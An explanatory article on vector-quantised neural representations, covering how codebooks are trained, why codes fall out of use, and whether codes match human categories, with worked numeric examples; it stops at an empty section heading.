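# Vector-quantised representations and whether their codes are meaningful units

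## What is a vector-quantised representation, and why might its codes be meaningful?

Vector quantisation (VQ) replaces a list of real numbers with the closest match from a fixed, finite catalogue. Engineers developed it to compress signals such as speech. In machine learning, it makes part of a neural network discrete. Only entries from the catalogue can pass through that part, so a single integer is enough to identify what passed. This is useful to researchers who study what networks represent, because they can count the integers, look them up and compare them with labels. They still have to test whether the integers stand for anything a person would recognise.

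A neural network transforms its input in stages. Each stage produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, and each number is the output of one unit, or neuron. An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into one or more activation vectors, usually with far fewer numbers in total than the input, and the decoder reconstructs the input from them as closely as it can. A vector-quantised autoencoder adds a codebook between the halves. The codebook is a learned list of K vectors, each containing as many numbers as one encoder output vector. Each entry is called a code, or often a "token" in work on speech and images, and has an index from 1 to K and a vector that stays fixed after training. For each vector z that the encoder produces, the quantiser computes the distance from z to every code's vector and passes the nearest one to the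 decoder in place of z, a step called nearest-neighbour lookup.

Suppose the codebook holds four codes in two dimensions and the encoder's output is (0.8, 0.3).

| Code | Vector | Squared distance from (0.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |

Code 2 is nearest, so the decoder receives (1, 0). Sending this result takes only 2 bits, enough to pick one of four codes, if the receiver has a copy of the codebook. Quantisation discards the remainder, (−0.2, 0.3). An output of (0.6, 0.45) would also become (1, 0), because every output whose first number is above 0.5 and whose second is below 0.5 is assigned code 2. In general, the codebook divides the space of possible vectors into K cells, one per code, and the decoder cannot distinguish two points in the same cell.

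### From rounding to learned codebooks

The oldest quantiser is rounding to the nearest whole number (Gray and Neuhoff, 1998, *Quantization*). Its codes are evenly spaced, which is inefficient when the data are unevenly distributed. Pulse-code modulation (PCM), an early digital technique for carrying speech, rounds each voltage sample to one of a limited number of levels. Telephone engineers had long known that these levels should be closer together at voltages where the signal often falls. Panter and Dite worked out that, with very many levels, the density of levels should follow the cube root of the probability density, so a voltage range eight times as likely gets levels twice as dense. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, derived the corresponding conditions for any finite number of levels, in work dating from 1957.

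The same conditions hold for vectors, and they suggest a procedure. It starts with K codes placed anywhere, assigns each data vector to its nearest code, moves each code to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until no code moves. If (0.8, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.2) are the vectors assigned to code 2 in the example above, the code moves from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.2). Neither step can increase the total squared error, but the final codebook may not be the best possible one. According to Gray and Neuhoff, Steinhaus described this procedure in 1956 without mentioning quantisation. Statisticians rediscovered it in the 1960s as a way to find clusters, under the name k-means, and Linde, Buzo and Gray popularised it in 1980 as a way to design codebooks. K-means uses only the data and a value of K, without labels, and it returns K cells whether or not the data fall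 into K natural groups.

The survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) describes k-means as still prevalent for extracting tokens from pretrained speech models. Researchers choose a layer of the trained network, run k-means on its activation vectors and use the cluster numbers as codes. A quantised representation can therefore come from a network that was trained without a codebook.

Specifying one of K codes takes log₂ K bits, rounded up to a whole number, so a representation with N positions takes N times that many. If some codes are much more common than others, giving the common ones shorter binary labels can bring the average number of bits per code down towards the entropy of code usage, which never exceeds log₂ K.

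*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, a model that learns its encoder, codebook and decoder together. Its training loss penalises poor reconstructions and encoder outputs that are far from their codes. In the main image experiment, each input was a 128 × 128 colour picture with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, or 393,216 bits. The encoder reduced it to a 32 × 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512. Each code takes 9 bits, since 512 is 2⁹, so the grid takes 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 bits, about 43 times fewer than the picture. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. The researchers then trained a second network to learn which codes tend to occur next to each other, and generated new pictures by sampling grids from it and decoding them.

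That two-stage recipe is the main reason for the interest in codebooks today. *Bridging the Gap between Continuous and Informative Discrete Representations* (2025) describes neural speech codecs, which compress audio, as an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder, and lists speech synthesis, speech-to-speech translation and music generation among their uses. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes the same layout in image generators, where a tokeniser turns the picture into a grid of symbols and a generative model learns to produce such grids. The survey *From Principles to Applications* (2025) adds video. World models, networks that predict how an environment will change in response to actions, can also run on codes. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a small one on DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D environment. Given six frames and a repeated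 action such as "move forward", it predicted ten more frames entirely as codes, which the decoder turned into pictures only afterwards.

### Why a narrow channel might yield meaningful codes

The 2017 paper also made a case that the codes could be meaningful, based on the observation that the important features of a signal usually span many of its dimensions. An object covers many pixels, and a phoneme (a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another, like the first sounds of "bat" and "pat") lasts for many samples of the waveform. Noise and imperceptible detail tend to be local. Suppose the encoder has 9,216 bits for a picture that began with 393,216. A bit that distinguishes sky from foliage in a region improves the decoder's guess about hundreds of pixels, while a bit that records noise in one pixel improves the guess about only that pixel. Training for good reconstruction with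 so few bits should therefore push the codes towards representing objects and phonemes rather than noise.

Van den Oord and colleagues compressed each DeepMind Lab frame to 27 bits, or three codes from codebooks of 512 entries, by training a second VQ-VAE on the codes of the first. The reconstructions kept much of the scene, including the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but not the exact pixel values, and the decoder generated the fine texture. This fits the argument, but it also shows how much depends on the decoder. In *Variable-rate discrete representation learning*, Dieleman, Nash and colleagues (2021) chose a decoder that generates audio sample by sample because it can model most of the local structure without help from the codes, which leaves the codes free for higher-level content. With a weaker decoder, the codes would have to carry more of the local detail.

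The codes' discrete form is another reason they might be meaningful. Language is a sequence of symbols, and speech and music have symbolic notations, so a discrete representation seems a natural fit. Dieleman and colleagues contrast a codebook with plain rounding. Rounded values are ordered, with 3 between 2 and 4, so neighbouring values cannot easily stand for unrelated things. Codes 17 and 18 of a codebook have no such order, so each can correspond to its own feature of the input. Similar expectations persist in a textbook on generative models, where Lu (2026) says that compressing data through a bottleneck leads separate directions in the compressed space to match separate attributes, such as a speaker's identity or emotional tone.

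### What efficient compression leaves open

A codebook can be as efficient as possible without having one code per concept, because reconstruction error is measured without reference to human categories. For example, Fejes Tóth showed in 1959 that for points spread evenly over a region of the plane, the best codebook with very many codes divides the region into hexagons, as Gray and Neuhoff recount. Evenly spread points form no groups, so the hexagons correspond only to locations.

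The same problem can arise in data with real groups. Codes concentrate where data are dense, so a common category can take up a dozen codes while several rare ones share a single code. Dieleman and colleagues add that compression tends to obscure meaningful structure, especially when it includes a final stage of variable-length coding. A fixed grid creates another problem by giving two seconds of silence as many codes as two seconds of speech. The codes for the silence will record irrelevant detail because there is nothing else to record.

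Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, measured how closely efficient clusters match human categories. They assembled 1,049 everyday items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, such as robins under birds and chairs under furniture. They took the activation vectors or input embeddings of those words in more than 40 language models and ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored agreement with adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 on their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layers. Agreement on the inner structure of categories was weaker. In most models, a word's closeness to its category name had a correlation of less than 0.2 with how typical people judged the item to be.

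Shani and colleagues also compared the two ways of grouping on a single score, where lower means more efficient. The score adds the information that a cluster label gives about the item to the average squared distance of items from their cluster's centre. The k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers interpret this as a difference in strategy, with models built for compression and people for flexible use. But k-means minimises squared distance to the centre in the model's own space, so almost any other grouping would look inefficient by comparison. The result is still good evidence that the k-means and human groupings differ. However, these were clusters of words in ordinary language models, not codes from a network trained with a codebook.

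### One code for a mixture of features

Another difficulty lies in the activation vectors that a codebook has to summarise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the gender of a word, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. When several features are present at once, the vector is the weighted sum of their directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but when d is large it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these directions to store more features than it has neurons, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. This is called superposition, and it works best when each feature is rarely active, so that few are active at once.

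Elhage and colleagues showed the effect directly in a toy model, a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Single neurons in such a network respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the toy results carry over to large networks.

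A codebook index is a single item, but the code it selects still has to approximate a vector that blends several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the possible patterns of active features far outnumber the features themselves. Twenty features that can each be on or off give about a million patterns, too many for 512 codes to represent separately. A code in such a network is likely to stand for a bundle of features that often occur together, or for whichever feature moves the vector furthest. Sparse autoencoders instead rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, so that researchers can try to name each part of the blend.

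### Discrete, consistent, or human

People who call codes "meaningful" often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that the codes are discrete, which follows from how the network is built and needs no experiment. Discreteness doesn't imply that the codes mean anything, as the hexagon example shows.

A code is consistent if it stands for the same thing wherever it occurs, which depends on how the encoder and decoder use it. The code's vector never changes, but the decoder reads many codes together, so one code can contribute different things depending on the codes around it, as the letter h does in "ship" and "hat". Van den Oord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their network could make the meaning of a code depend on the codes before it and would compress better by doing so. Their best evidence for consistency is an experiment in which they encoded one person's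 speech and decoded it with another person's identity, which changed the voice but kept the words. However, the decoder received the speaker's identity separately, so there was little need for the codes to carry it, and the evidence consisted of audio samples rather than measurements of each code.

A match with a human category is a stronger claim, and testing it requires labels from outside the network, such as the phoneme transcripts that the 2017 paper compared with its speech codes. A perfectly consistent code can fail this test. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as properties that people understand, because a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold might discover an important chemical structure that nobody has a concept for yet. A category can also be fully present in a representation without matching any single code, if the network represents it with a combination of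 codes, as English writes one sound with the two letters "sh".

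## How is a codebook learned, and why do many codes go unused?

A VQ-VAE learns its encoder, decoder and codebook together by gradient descent. After each batch of inputs, backpropagation calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each number in the network rose slightly. The training program then shifts each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only where small changes in the network cause small changes in the loss, and choosing the nearest code breaks that condition. Researchers have found several ways round the problem, but most can leave much of the codebook unused.

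### A choice without a gradient

In the four-code example, the codes are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder output (0.8, 0.3) selects code 2. If a change to the encoder moves that output to (0.81, 0.3), the decoder still receives (1, 0) and the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero inside a cell. At the border between two cells, the decoder's input jumps from one code to another, so no gradient exists there. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so this zero stops the encoder from learning anything from the reconstruction.

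Van den Oord and colleagues adapted an existing method, the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at the decoder's input and copies it to the encoder's output, as if the quantiser had passed its input through unchanged. In software, the decoder's input becomes z + sg[q − z], where z is the encoder output, q is the selected code, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. The sum equals q, but its rate of change with respect to z is 1. Because z and q have the same number of dimensions, a direction that would improve the decoder's input is also a reasonable direction to move z. Enough such moves can carry z across a border, and the encoder then selects a different code.

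The copied gradient is biased because it is computed at q, not at z. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, illustrate this with the loss x² + y², where (x, y) is the decoder's input and the gradient is (2x, 2y). At the encoder output (0.8, 0.3), the gradient would be (1.6, 0.6), but the straight-through estimator uses the gradient at code 2, which is (2, 0). The output (0.6, 0.45) lies in the same cell and also gets (2, 0), although its own gradient would be (1.2, 0.9). Every output in a cell gets the same gradient, whether it lies next to its code or at the cell's edge.

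*Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) defines the straight-through error as the gap q − z. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive that the resulting error in the gradient is at most the length of this gap times the curvature of the loss at the code. For (0.8, 0.3), the gap has length 0.36 and the curvature is 2, so the limit is 0.72. The actual error, (2, 0) minus (1.6, 0.6), also has length 0.72. Codes closer to the encoder's outputs therefore make the straight-through estimator more accurate.

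Fifty and colleagues tried removing the bias altogether by computing the gradient at z itself, both exactly and with a curvature-based approximation, but both versions performed poorly. They attribute this to the encoder training as part of an ordinary autoencoder with no codebook, while the decoder trains on quantised inputs.

### The three terms of the loss

The straight-through estimator sends the reconstruction gradient past the codebook, so the codes need a training signal of their own. The VQ-VAE's loss supplies it in the second of three terms:

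L = −log p(x | q) + ‖sg[z] − q‖² + β‖z − sg[q]‖²

| Term | What it penalises | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, −log p(x \| q) | A decoder that gives the original input x a low probability | The decoder, and the encoder through the straight-through estimator |
| Codebook, ‖sg[z] − q‖² | A selected code far from the encoder output | The selected code |
| Commitment, β‖z − sg[q]‖² | An encoder output far from its code | The encoder |

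The 2017 paper prints the first term as log p, without the minus sign. The term needs the minus sign because training minimises the loss and should raise the probability of the original input. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) include it in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*.

The second and third terms measure the same squared distance, and the stop-gradient determines whether the code or the encoder output moves. In the four-code example, the codebook term pulls code 2 from (1, 0) towards the encoder output at (0.8, 0.3). The commitment term pulls the encoder output towards (1, 0) with strength β. Van den Oord and colleagues used β = 0.25, which makes this pull a quarter as strong as the codebook term's. They found no difference in results for values from 0.1 to 2.0. They added the commitment term because the encoder's outputs could otherwise keep growing faster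 than the codes could follow.

The loss of a variational autoencoder (VAE), the continuous model on which the VQ-VAE builds, has a further term that compares the encoder's output distribution with a fixed prior. The VQ-VAE's encoder assigns all probability to one code and its prior treats all K codes as equally likely, so this term always equals log K and has no effect on training. Nothing in the loss therefore rewards the network for using more of its codebook.

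### Updating a code by moving average

The 2017 paper's appendix gives an alternative to the codebook term, which many later systems adopted. K-means would move each code to the mean of its members, but a training program sees only one small batch at a time. The alternative keeps two running totals for each code, a count N of its members and a sum m of their vectors, and fades both a little at every batch. With a decay of 0.99, the value that van den Oord and colleagues recommend, the update is:

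- N becomes 0.99 × N + 0.01 × (number of new members)
- m becomes 0.99 × m + 0.01 × (sum of new members)
- the code moves to m / N

Suppose code 2 has a count of 10 and a running sum of (10, 0), which puts it at (1, 0). A batch arrives with two members, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), whose sum is (1.7, 0.4). The count becomes 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92, and the running sum becomes 0.99 × (10, 0) + 0.01 × (1.7, 0.4) = (9.917, 0.004). Dividing the sum by the count puts the new code at about (0.9997, 0.0004). K-means on this batch alone would have moved the code to (0.85, 0.2). If every later batch brought the same two members, the code would need about 180 batches to cover half that distance.

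A code with no members in a batch does not move, because N and m both shrink by 1 per cent and their ratio stays the same. The codebook term does not move such a code either, since it includes only selected codes. Łańcucki and colleagues showed that if the count stays at 1, the moving average is identical to gradient descent on the codebook term with a particular learning rate, or step size. Tracking the count mostly adjusts that rate for each code according to how often it is selected.

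### The 2017 comparison with continuous models

Before 2017, researchers had struggled to train discrete networks as well as continuous ones. Van den Oord and colleagues compared their method, the VQ-VAE, with an ordinary continuous VAE and with VIMCO, an earlier method that trains discrete variables by drawing many random samples. All three used the same basic architecture and were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The measure was bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value of a test image, where lower is better. The continuous VAE scored 4.51, the VQ-VAE 4.67 and VIMCO 5.14.

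The VQ-VAE closed about three quarters of the gap between VIMCO and the continuous model. All three numbers are bounds, so the true values could be somewhat better. Three years later, Łańcucki and colleagues obtained 4.68 with a similar network, and their best changes to codebook training lowered it only to 4.66.

### Other ways to pass a gradient

Gumbel-softmax, which dates from 2016, replaces the hard choice of one code with a weighted mixture during training. The encoder gives each code i a probability πᵢ. The method adds a random number gᵢ to log πᵢ, divides the result by a "temperature" τ, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

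yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

These weights change smoothly with the encoder's output, so backpropagation works. In a simplified example without the random numbers, each code's score is minus its squared distance from (0.8, 0.3). At τ = 1, codes 1 to 4 get weights of 21, 39, 14 and 26 per cent. At τ = 0.1, code 2 gets 98 per cent. Lowering the temperature therefore puts nearly all the weight on one code.

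However, the decoder can learn to decode the mixture itself. Van den Oord and colleagues tried a related soft-to-hard method and reported that the decoder always learned to invert it, so no real quantisation took place. A common variant avoids this by passing only the top code to the decoder and using the soft weights for the gradient, which brings back some bias. Gumbel-softmax training usually also includes a loss term that pushes the encoder towards using all codes equally, but its effect may not last beyond training. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of DALL-E, OpenAI's early image generator, which kept most codes active during training but used only a small subset afterwards.

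The rotation trick keeps the hard choice of code but changes the gradient copied back to the encoder. Fifty and colleagues treat quantisation as a rotation and rescaling that map z exactly onto q, and they hold the rotation and scale constant during backpropagation. The decoder still receives q. Backpropagation rotates the gradient by the angle between q and z, so that it makes the same angle with z as it made with q. Encoder outputs in different parts of a cell therefore get different gradients, which can push them apart or pull them together. The researchers tested this on VQGAN, an image model that extends the VQ-VAE with a second network trained to tell reconstructions from real pictures. Codebook usage rose from 2 to 27 per cent. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of two sets of images differ, fell from 5.0 to 1.1.

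In *DiVeQ*, Vali, Bäckström and Solin (2025) write the decoder's input as z plus an error vector. The vector's length is the distance from z to q, and its direction is from z to q, apart from a very small amount of random noise. Backpropagation treats the direction as constant but computes gradients through the length, which depends on both z and q. The reconstruction loss can therefore train the codes directly, without the codebook and commitment terms.

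The differences show up in the example with the loss x² + y², where the gradient at code 2 is (2, 0). The DiVeQ figures exclude the noise.

| Method | Gradient for output (0.8, 0.3) | Gradient for output (0.6, 0.45) | Reconstruction gradient for code 2, from (0.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | none |
| Rotation trick | (2.19, 0.82) | (2.13, 1.60) | none |
| DiVeQ | (1.38, 0.92) | (1.12, 0.99) | (0.62, −0.92) |

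DiVeQ splits the gradient between the encoder output and the code, and the two parts add up to (2, 0). The rotated gradient points the same way as the true gradient, (1.6, 0.6), only because this loss is symmetric around the origin.

None of these methods is best in every setting. Vali and colleagues trained VQGANs on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, and measured the FID of newly generated faces. With 256 codes, DiVeQ was best at 5.90, followed by the straight-through estimator at 6.64, Gumbel-softmax at 8.47 and the rotation trick at 9.32. With 4,096 codes, the rotation trick was best at 5.44 and DiVeQ was worst at 7.69. A learning rate ten times higher, with larger batches, raised the straight-through score to 334 at 256 codes and the Gumbel-softmax scores to between 41 and 309, which means training had failed.

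Vali and colleagues also offer a variant, SF-DiVeQ, that joins the codes into a chain and quantises each output to a point on a line between neighbouring codes. It avoided such failures and used the whole codebook. But the decoder's input can then lie anywhere between two codes, so an index no longer identifies exactly what the decoder received, and the codebook loses its main convenience for interpretation.

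### How codes fall out of use

Codebook collapse occurs when a few codes receive nearly all the inputs. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the encoder changing while the codebook is learned. Each encoder update shifts the outputs for all inputs, but the codes for inputs absent from the current batch stay where they were. If an input's output is now closer to another code, its old code may never be the nearest again. A code that is not the nearest to any output gets no updates, so it cannot move back to where the outputs are.

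In the four-code example, suppose the encoder's outputs form four equal clusters, one around each code, and the encoder then shifts all its outputs by 1 along the first dimension. The clusters are now at (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Code 2 is nearest to the first two clusters and code 4 to the other two, so each moves to the middle of its new members, at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). Codes 1 and 3 have no members and stay at (0, 0) and (0, 1). Half the codebook is now dead, and each remaining code covers two clusters that used to have their own codes. Real encoders shift by smaller steps, but a code that needs 180 batches to move half the distance to the middle of its members can still fall behind.

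The loss can then make this pattern persist. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the commitment term draws encoder outputs towards the selected codes and the codebook term draws those codes towards the outputs, while neither term affects the rest of the codebook. They also showed that a poor starting position can be enough to cause collapse, even when the encoder is fixed. In a toy experiment, they scattered ten codes around the origin and trained them on two distant target points. Only the two codes nearest the targets moved.

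Łańcucki and colleagues observed that if the code vectors have much larger magnitudes than the encoder's outputs, nearly all outputs map to the shortest code, because it is closest to the origin. If the codes are shorter than the outputs, the choice depends on direction and many codes come into use. Batch size also affects code use, because a larger batch includes outputs that map to more codes before the encoder next changes. Lu and colleagues found that reconstructions in a standard VQ-VAE improved steadily as batch size increased.

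Most of a codebook can go unused. Fang and colleagues trained standard VQ-VAEs with different codebook sizes on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces. The network used 3.8 per cent of its codes when it had 16,384, 1.2 per cent when it had 50,000, and 0.6 per cent when it had 100,000. That is roughly 600 codes in each case, so enlarging the codebook sixfold only added unused codes.

### Two measures of usage

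These percentages are utilisation rates, the share of codes used for at least one input. Utilisation is easy to read but is a poor measure of how evenly a network uses its codes. If four codes receive 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent of the inputs, utilisation is 100 per cent even though the network nearly always uses the same code.

This imbalance can be measured by perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of code usage, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the share of inputs that select code k. For the four codes, using natural logarithms, 0.97 × log 0.97 is about −0.030 and 0.01 × log 0.01 is about −0.046. The entropy is about 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, which gives a perplexity of about 1.18. Perfectly even usage would give 4, so perplexity can be read as the effective number of codes in use.

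Utilisation and perplexity can rank systems differently. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Fang and colleagues compared moving-average updates with Online VQ, a method that relocates little-used codes, giving each method 16,384 codes. Online VQ had higher utilisation (22.2 per cent against 14.5) but lower perplexity (1,466 against 1,862), because it used its codes less evenly. Utilisation also depends on how many inputs a researcher examines, since a code counts as used after a single selection and further inputs can only add to the total.

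### Keeping codes in use

The simplest remedy is to restart dead codes. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) counted how often each code was selected over a window of ten batches on ImageNet, and moved codes below a threshold to an average of recent encoder outputs. They tried thresholds from 1 to 5 selections and found that 2 worked best. Perplexity rose and reconstruction error fell, both in a plain VQ-VAE and in one with two levels of codes.

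An older and more drastic version re-estimates the whole codebook. Łańcucki and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on phoneme labels, with a codebook in the middle of the network. Early in training, they periodically ran k-means on recent encoder outputs. They also rescaled the encoder outputs and used ten times the normal learning rate for the codebook. Together, these changes raised perplexity from 16 to 574 and cut the phoneme error rate from 16.9 to 9.8 per cent, lower than the 11.6 per cent of the same network without a codebook. Usage alone does not explain the gain, because moving-average updates gave an error of 10.5 per cent with a perplexity of only 62, while the higher learning rate without k-means gave 13.1 per cent with a perplexity of 151.

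Another remedy is to shorten the code vectors. A learned projection reduces the encoder's output to fewer dimensions before the lookup, which makes it easier for codes to lie near the outputs. Lu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on CelebA-HQ with 1,024 codes. Going from 64 dimensions to 3 raised the share of codes used from 3 per cent to 100 per cent and improved the reconstruction FID from 25.8 to 18.5. Reyhanian and Wiskott found 8 dimensions best on ImageNet, and quality dropped sharply below that. The benefit of using fewer dimensions was small once they had also added restarts and a starting codebook drawn from encoder outputs. With 8,192 codes, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of reconstruction accuracy in which higher is better, was 35.3 decibels at 8 dimensions and 35.1 at 128.

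SimVQ, the method of Zhu and colleagues, fills a codebook C with random vectors, freezes C, and multiplies it by a learned square matrix W. The network then looks up the nearest row of CW. Because all codes share W, updating it to adjust one selected code also moves the others.

In the four-code example, suppose W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the codes where they are. The output (0.8, 0.3) selects code 2, and one training step with a learning rate of 0.25 changes the first row of W, and with it code 2, from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.15). Code 4, which is the sum of both rows, moves to (0.9, 1.15) although no input selected it. Codes 1 and 3 do not move, because their first coordinate is zero. With random starting vectors, almost every code has a nonzero value in every coordinate, so almost every code moves. C must be frozen for this to work. When Zhu and colleagues trained C and W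 together, the selected codes moved without the others, W hardly changed, and the collapse returned.

A shared linear map also restricts where the codes can go. Code 1 at (0, 0) can never move, whatever W becomes. Lu and colleagues object that a codebook with such restrictions will not in general reach a k-means solution, and their tests partly support this objection. SimVQ used every code in all settings, but with 8,912 codes of 3 dimensions its FID was 21.7, against 17.9 for moving-average updates. At 64 dimensions, where a linear map has far more freedom, SimVQ was better, at 14.4 against 19.4. Lu and colleagues' alternative, which scored 13.7, replaces the matrix with a small transformer that can adjust each code based on the others. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator (2023)* had earlier proposed a simpler shared map, a common mean and scale for all codes, also to let gradients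 reach codes that no input selects.

Distribution matching works on the codebook as a whole. Fang and colleagues add a loss term that compares the mean and spread of the codes with the mean and spread of the encoder's outputs. The gradient of this term goes only to the codebook, so it moves the codes to where the outputs are without restricting the encoder. Their results on FFHQ with 16,384 codes were:

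| Training rule | Utilisation | Perplexity | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VQ-VAE loss | 3.8% | 527 | 27.83 |
| Moving average | 14.0% | 1,796 | 28.39 |
| Online VQ (relocating little-used codes) | 11.7% | 1,115 | 27.68 |
| Distribution matching | 100% | 15,713 | 29.03 |

Distribution matching used every code even with a codebook of 100,000, at a perplexity of about 93,000. Reconstruction improved much less than code usage did. With 16,384 codes, perplexity rose thirtyfold, while the reconstruction loss fell by about a fifth. Online VQ used three times as many codes as the standard loss but reconstructed the faces slightly worse.

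Lu and colleagues give an even clearer example of full usage without good codes. With 64 codes of 64 dimensions, moving-average updates used the whole codebook but had an FID of 159, compared with 23 for SimVQ. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they found full usage with moving averages at every codebook size they tried, so how much a codebook collapses depends heavily on the set-up. Codebooks with fixed entries on a regular grid avoid these training problems because they have no code positions to learn.

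Lu and colleagues also ask why the codebook should be learned during training at all. If the trouble comes from the encoder changing during training, one could train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it, and run k-means on the encoder's outputs, which would take less computation. They suggest that quantising during training may stop the autoencoder from copying its input, but they know of no study that has analysed this.

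### What usage means for interpretation

Researchers interpret a code by looking at the inputs that select it. No input selects a dead code, so it has no meaning to find. Researchers could still feed its vector to the decoder, but they would learn little about what the network represents, because the decoder never had to reconstruct anything from that vector in training. A claim about "a codebook of 16,384 codes" may therefore apply to only about 600 of them. Codebook language models also have unused codes and uneven usage.

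Pressure towards even usage may split common concepts across several codes and merge rare ones. Suppose a codebook has 100 codes and each must receive exactly 1 per cent of the inputs. If silence makes up 20 per cent of a set of recordings, it must be split across at least 20 codes. A sound that makes up 0.1 per cent cannot have a code to itself, because its code must also receive other inputs to reach 1 per cent.

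Some of this happens without any such pressure. When a codebook has very many codes and the lowest possible squared error, the density of codes is proportional to the density of the data raised to the power d/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 1, this is the cube-root rule that Panter and Dite found for voltage levels. For d = 8, a region where data are ten times as dense gets about six times as many codes per unit of volume. Fang and colleagues invert the exponent, giving (d + 2)/d, but their conclusion still holds because both versions approach 1 as d grows. In high dimensions, the number of codes in a region is therefore roughly proportional to the amount of data there.

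The experiments on distribution matching, SimVQ and restarts described here do not settle whether trained codebooks split and merge concepts in this way, because they measure reconstruction and usage but do not compare codes with labelled categories. The closest evidence comes from the speech recogniser of Łańcucki and colleagues, whose last layer predicted phonemes from one code at a time. English has about 40 phonemes, so an effective 16 codes were too few to keep them all apart, which fits the high error rate. An effective 574 codes left room for many per phoneme. Wider usage therefore probably reduced merging and increased splitting in this recogniser. But it was trained on phoneme labels, which pushed it to keep phonemes apart, and an autoencoder has no such training signal. The researchers also did not report which phonemes each code covered.

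## What decides how coarse or fine a code is?

The granularity of a codebook is how much of the input each code covers and how finely the codes distinguish between inputs of that length. A codebook can be coarse in one respect and fine in the other. For example, one code per second of speech, chosen from a codebook of a million, would cover a long stretch but still distinguish many different sounds within it. Designers set most of this before training by choosing the size of the codebook, the spacing of the codes, the number of codebooks and the training objective.

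### The number of codes

Suppose eight short recordings each yield one measurement. The four recordings of a vowel that speakers pronounce in two ways give 0, 1, 4 and 5. Two recordings of a consonant give 10 and 11, and two of a similar consonant give 13 and 14. For each K, the table gives the grouping with the lowest total squared error, which k-means is designed to find.

| K | Best grouping | Squared error | Effect on the three categories |
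|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | 207.5 | all merged |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 5 / 10, 11, 13, 14 | 27 | consonants merged |
| 3 | 0, 1 / 4, 5 / 10, 11, 13, 14 | 11 | vowel split, consonants merged |
| 4 | 0, 1 / 4, 5 / 10, 11 / 13, 14 | 2 | vowel split |
| 8 | one each | 0 | all split |

No value of K gives one code per category. Even at K = 3, the grouping that matches the three categories has an error of 18, and k-means gets a lower error by splitting the vowel and merging the consonants. A codebook can therefore split some categories and merge others even when K equals the number of known categories.

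Extra codes reduce the error slowly when vectors have many dimensions. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* defines distortion as the average squared distance between a vector and its code. It shows that for the hardest data in d dimensions, distortion shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/d), where K is the number of codes. Halving the distortion therefore takes twice as many codes in two dimensions and 256 times as many in 16. The researchers tested this on 16-number vectors from ImageNet photographs, using a training method that keeps nearly all codes in use. Going from 1,024 codes to 65,536 lowered the distortion from 0.318 to 0.201, a fall of 37 per cent, compared with the 41 per cent the formula gives.

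A designer can also use bits for more codes per picture. At log₂ K bits per code, 512 codes from a codebook of 16,384 take 7,168 bits, and so do 1,024 codes from a codebook of 128. The distortion was almost the same, 0.234 in the first case and 0.243 in the second, although the first codebook had 128 times as many entries. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to how many codes a kind of data "really" has.

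### The stretch of input behind each code

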